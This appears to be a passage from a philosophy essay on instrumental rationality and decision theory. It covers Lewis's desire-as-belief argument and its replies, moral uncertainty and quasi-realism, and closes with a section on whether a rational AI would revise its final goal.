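A different challenge concerns consistency, the one thing the instrumental view allows rationality to judge. A man might prefer the city to the suburb, the suburb to the village and the village to the city. He could deny that his preferences run in a circle by saying that "the village when I could have had the city" and "the village when I could have had the suburb" are different options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same move can explain away any apparent inconsistency, so the requirement to be consistent rules nothing out. Some philosophers, including John Broome, respond by limiting which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. This limit allows the requirement to rule out some preferences again, but only by judging some of the things people might want.

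Defenders of the instrumental view could instead treat the theory as a description of people that sets no standard they could fail to meet. Or they could appeal to simplicity and count options as different only if the man's other behaviour shows that he cares about the difference. The second answer seems better because it turns the dispute into a question about what the man wants.

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that the instrumental view fails by its own standards. Its defenders say that a rational person maximizes expected utility and that utility measures her preferences. Wedgwood considers three accounts of what a preference would have to be for this to be true.

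A person may be drawn to reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* from cover to cover because it would be illuminating, and repelled by it because it would be a slog. Such mixed feelings are normal and not irrational, but they don't put the options in a single order. This counts against the idea that a preference is a matter of liking one thing more than another.

Perhaps a preference is a kind of choice. Wedgwood borrows Broome's example of someone who can join the army or the church and thinks neither career better than the other. A second army post that pays $500 more is better than the first but still not better than the church. If only the first post and the church are available, she counts both as eligible. If the better-paid post is also available, she rules out the first post but keeps the church. So whether she prefers the church to the first army post depends on what else is available,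 and assigning each option a fixed number can't represent that dependence.

The remaining answer, that to prefer an option is to believe it is better, can make preference a poor guide to choice. Suppose a woman is 55% confident that option A is better than option B by one unit, and 45% confident that B is better by a hundred. She believes A is probably better, but she would be foolish to choose it, because B's expected advantage is 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 1 = 44.45 units. She should choose according to how good she expects each option to be. Once she has those expectations, Wedgwood argues, talk of preferences and utility adds nothing, and a rational choice is one that maximizes expected "choiceworthiness".

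Wedgwood's argument seems right about the role of beliefs about value. Schulz's rule has the same structure, but Katherine's hypotheses are about what she wants. Wedgwood's argument doesn't show that the relevant goodness must be independent of the person's desires, so a Humean can accept most of it. Wedgwood also concedes that, for any ordinary kind of good, a rational person may choose a certain 100 units over an even chance of 0 or 201. Choiceworthiness must therefore be a special kind of goodness that fits the theory of rational choice, and Humeans say much the same about utility.

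### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

If rational people want things because they believe them to be good, we could criticize their wants by criticizing those beliefs. Lewis argued that this connection between desire and belief is impossible for anyone who also follows decision theory. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) gives the example of a philosophy department that must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. An opponent of Hume says that your belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you also had a desire to hire the best candidate, and that a "cold" desire can move a person as well as a warm one can.

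To test the opponent's view, let A stand for "the department hires Meane" and G for "it would be good if the department hired Meane". P is your credence, and V(A) is how strongly you want A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simpler of Lewis's two proofs has five steps.

1. The thesis is that a rational person wants something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good: V(A) = P(G). This has to hold whatever her credences are, so it must still hold after she learns something.
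2. Suppose she learns that A is true. By Bayes' rule, her new credence in G is P(G | A), her old credence in G given A. By the thesis, her new desire for A has the same strength: V_A(A) = P(G | A).
3. Lewis assumes that learning that A is true does not change how much she wants it: V_A(A) = V(A). This assumption is called invariance.
4. Together these give P(G | A) = P(G). In words, whether the department hires Meane must be no evidence at all about whether hiring him would be good.
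5. Ordinary learning can destroy this independence. The thesis and invariance then require two different numbers to be equal.

To see the last step, suppose you start with a credence of 1/2 in each of A and G and regard them as independent. A reliable colleague tells you that the department will hire Meane only if hiring him would be good. This rules out one of the four possibilities and raises the probabilities of the other three proportionally.

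| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| The department hires him, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The department hires him, and that is not good | 1/4 | 0 |
| It doesn't hire him, though that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It doesn't hire him, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Your credence in G is now 2/3, so by the thesis you want Meane's appointment to degree 2/3. If you learned that he had the job, your credence in G would rise to 1, and so would your desire. But invariance requires your desire to stay the same when you learn this, which is a contradiction. You can avoid it only if you are already certain about these things or refuse to learn from your colleague.

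This matters beyond the dispute about Hume. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that G could equally be the claim that hiring Meane would satisfy your own considered desires, rather than a claim about objective goodness. If Lewis were right, even a perfectly rational person who cared only about getting what she wanted could not keep her desires in line with her beliefs about what would satisfy them.

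### What each reply gives up

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reduce the dispute to three claims that can't all be true:

- Desire always matches belief about what is desirable.
- Learning that something is true never changes the desire for it.
- Whether something is true is sometimes evidence about whether it is desirable.

A Humean rejects the first claim. Bradley and List show that one can keep the first two by treating facts and values as independent. Every possibility then has a factual part and an evaluative part, and its probability is the product of the two parts' probabilities. Purely factual news never changes anyone's credences about value, so the contradiction can't arise.

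Someone who treats facts and values as independent in this way cannot learn her values from experience. The choir evening was useful to the lawyer only because being moved by it was evidence that music was worth 8 to her, and if she assumed independence, no feeling could be evidence about her values. Bradley and List recognize that facts and values may be correlated, and they think a person who accepts such correlations should give up invariance.

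Bradley and Stefánsson argue that invariance was false all along in Jeffrey's decision theory, the version Lewis used. On a standard interpretation of that theory, how much a person wants something is how welcome the news of it would be, and news of something already certain has a value of 0. Suppose surviving the day is 100 units better than dying. If someone has an even chance of surviving, the news that she will survive is worth +50 and the news that she will die is worth −50. If she is 99% sure to survive, the values are +1 and −99, and once she is certain, the news that she will survive is worth 0. People who believe in objective values may dislike making desirability depend on probability. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the zero point moves, and that the order of better and worse possibilities stays the same.

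They don't think this saves the thesis in its simple form. Suppose you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, but a credence can't go above 1, so your desire to save both can't match your belief that it would be good. This happens because you can be certain that something would be good even when the good is small. With six friends in the water, desire could match belief only if your credence that it would be good to save any one of them were no higher than about 1/6.

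In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) avoids the difficulty by letting goodness come in degrees. On his account, a rational person desires something to the degree of its expected goodness. If a good appointment counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, your desire for Meane's appointment is the average goodness of the ways it might turn out if he got the job. That was 1/2 before your colleague spoke and is 1 afterwards, and it stays at 1 if you learn that he has the job, so no contradiction follows. Bradley and Stefánsson, who measure desire as the value of news, find the thesis consistent only if the content of a claim such as "this is good to degree 5" can change with the agent's state of mind.

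Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept his thesis, so it doesn't refute either of them. A Humean can say that "goodness" here is just a measure of what the person wants. The adaptive agents described earlier fit Broome's thesis well.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, keep the equation V(A) = P(G) but let G, the claim that A is good, change with the agent's credences. Lewis's proof holds that claim fixed. On some theories of value, though, a person who calls something good is reporting her own approval of it, so what she means changes with her credences, and the two sides of the equation can stay equal. Hájek and Pettit think several respectable theories have this feature, including some on which the right action is the one that maximizes the good the agent expects. Lewis had foreseen this reply and called it too easy.

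This view makes disagreement hard to explain. If you say that hiring Meane would be good and I deny it, we are each reporting an attitude, and both reports can be true. Likewise, someone who approved on Monday and disapproves on Friday has nothing to take back, so she can't say that she was wrong. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike will treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that somebody has made a mistake. This is reasonable between people with similar information, but it doesn't settle who made it.

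*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests two other responses to Lewis's result, switching to a version of causal decision theory or limiting the result to impossibly idealized agents. Bradley and Stefánsson think their example of the drowning friends also refutes simple causal versions of the thesis. None of this shows that people's desires actually follow their beliefs about value, and Ashwell's example of a patient who believes in flossing but doesn't want to floss is evidence that they often don't. But Lewis did not show that a rational person's desires can't follow such beliefs. For someone who learns about her own values, Broome's version has the least serious drawbacks.

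### Ignorance of fact and ignorance of value

Under decision theory, people are excused for acting on reasonable but false beliefs about facts. Jill, the physician, does the right thing by prescribing the safe drug, even though one of the other drugs would have cured her patient. Elizabeth Harman, in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), and Brian Weatherson, in *Normative Externalism* (2019), argue that doubts about value should not count in the same way.

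Suppose a woman is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible, in which case a steak is worth +1, and 10% sure that it is gravely wrong, in which case it is worth −50. If she weights each value by its probability, the steak is worth 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, and she should leave it. On Harman's and Weatherson's view, how confident she is that eating meat is permissible has no bearing on whether it is wrong. Harman stresses cases in which someone sincerely holds a terrible moral view. A rule that people should follow their moral beliefs would require him to do terrible things, and we don't usually think that his sincerity justifies or excuses them.

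Weatherson adds an objection about motives, developing an idea of Michael Smith's. A good person helps her friend because she cares about her friend. Someone who helps only because she wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, seems to care about the wrong thing. He also points to a regress. If a person should allow for her doubts about morality, she should presumably also allow for doubts about how to allow for them, and so on.

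William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend the opposite view in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). One reply is to distinguish what would be right from what it makes sense to do given one's beliefs. The sincere fanatic does something terrible, but he may still be acting sensibly given what he believes. Defenders can also answer the objection about motives. A woman who cares about animals and about her family's traditions may not know which should give way. Asking what would be right doesn't replace her concern for either, and without asking she has no way to decide. The regress also arises for factual uncertainty, since people can doubt the correct way to handle it, but hardly anyone concludes that facts are irrelevant.

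Harman's and Weatherson's arguments are much weaker when applied to doubts about one's own wants. The fanatic is at fault because he is indifferent to something that matters whether or not he recognizes it. If Katherine wrongly believes that she doesn't want another child, she has not ignored anyone's claims. She is mistaken about a fact, though one that concerns her values, and the case against moral hedging doesn't imply that she should disregard that fact. The motive objection partly carries over, since it would be odd if Katherine wanted a second child only because having one would satisfy a desire of hers. But she can use her beliefs about her desires when choosing without wanting anything for that reason, just as a man can check his calendar to keep a promise without caring about calendars.

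### Whether one's deepest values could be mistaken

Someone who thinks that values come from attitudes might still want to say that her deepest values could be wrong. Simon Blackburn holds that moral judgments express attitudes and do not describe a separate realm of moral facts, but his quasi-realism tries to show that people who accept this can still speak of moral truth and moral mistakes. On his account, when I worry that one of my moral views is mistaken, I worry that I would give it up if my outlook improved, for instance through more information or wider sympathy.

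Andy Egan argued in 2007 that this works for shallow views but not for the deepest ones:

1. My view is mistaken only if some change that I would count as an improvement would lead me to abandon it.
2. A fundamental view is one that no such change would lead me to abandon.
3. So none of my fundamental views can be mistaken.
4. Other people's fundamental views can be mistaken, because improvements by their standards may not be improvements by mine.

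The quasi-realist therefore seems to have a guarantee against deep moral error that she can't extend to anyone else. It would be smug to believe that one has such a guarantee, and nothing about the quasi-realist makes her a plausible exception.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that he never accepted the step from "no improvement would change my mind" to "my view is true". Accepting it, he said, would mean taking an arrogant moral stand. A person can worry that her ideas about what counts as an improvement are faulty, in which case a view might survive every change she would welcome and still be wrong. The reply seems fair, but if a quasi-realist says that her standards of improvement may be faulty, Egan can ask what that worry amounts to. If she answers by mentioning further improvements, the argument starts again. She can believe in general that some of her deepest values may be mistaken, but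 she will find it hard to explain what would make any particular one a mistake.

Egan's argument allows that people can be wrong about what their values are. A woman may regard loyalty to her firm as one of her deepest values and then abandon it after reading a single report on how the firm treats its workers. A quasi-realist can say that she overestimated how deeply she held this value, since that error concerns what her attitudes are, not whether they are correct.

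### Whether a rational agent could revise a final goal

Many writers on AI think that a rational machine would never choose to change its final goal. They argue that it would judge every action, including a change of goal, by the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, would keep that goal because giving it up would lead to fewer paperclips. Wolfhart Totschnig rejects this argument in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He thinks that a machine with a general understanding of the world could come to decide for itself what to aim at.

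A machine's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of everything else. If a machine told to make paperclips used up all the paper in the universe and everyone who might want to clip it, it is unclear whether the bent wires it produced would still be paperclips. More precise instructions wouldn't remove the problem, because technical terms also depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone given an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed existed, would have to decide whether to follow what its writers meant at the time or what they would have meant if they had known better.

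Totschnig's other reason is that a general intelligence would understand that a goal needs a value to support it, and would keep its goal only if it found one. He argues that it would therefore change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from its own will.

The argument about meaning is sound, but it describes a machine working out what its goal is. If the machine decides that useless wires were never paperclips, it has corrected a belief, and its goal may be unchanged. The argument about support assumes what Hume denied. A machine could understand that people regard its goal as baseless and not care, just as Parfit's man can understand the complaint about Tuesdays.

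In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) agrees with Totschnig that machines may change their goals, but for different reasons. No machine has a perfect model of the world, so even one that never meant to alter its utility function might do so by accident. A machine with limited time may also choose an action that is merely good enough, and one that must handle risk may not simply choose the action with the highest expected utility. Dennis thinks such machines might sometimes change their goals deliberately, but she is less convinced that autonomy requires this. A machine whose fixed aim was to serve humanity could start making paperclips, notice that people had enough of them and move on to something else, and most observers would call it autonomous. If people could also give such a machine its values and specify them accurately, it could be both autonomous and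 friendly.

An accidental change shows that a goal can change, but not that reasoning favoured the change. Whether reasoning favours a change depends on whether the machine is revising its goal or correcting a belief about it. Suppose a machine has a credence of 0.6 that its real goal is to make paperclips and 0.4 that it is to make staples. A full production run of the right product is worth 1. If the machine makes paperclips now, the expected value is 0.6. If it first rewrites itself to want only paperclips, the expected value is still 0.6, judged by the goal it has now. If it can first find out which product is right without losing any production, the expected value is 1. The same reasoning therefore favours keeping its goal and correcting its beliefs about that goal.

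A machine can also have an instrumental reason for a real revision. Suppose it could make 600,000 paperclips alone, and a rival offers to make a million if the machine will permanently switch to wanting staples. The machine should accept, given its present goal. A machine may also have preferences about its own preferences, as many people do, and change a goal to suit them. In both cases the revision serves something the machine already values, which on the instrumental view is the only way revising a final goal can be rational.

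People do seem to change their final goals in other ways. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions people who saw no reason to care about slavery because it happened to others, and who later came to believe that it mattered. It treats this as a change in whom they ultimately cared about, but some of them might have discovered that they already cared. Suppose a slave-owner's son reads a former slave's memoir and can no longer defend his father. If the book would have moved him just as much ten years earlier, he probably cared about suffering all along. If not, he has a new goal, and on the instrumental view he was not reasoning badly before he acquired it.
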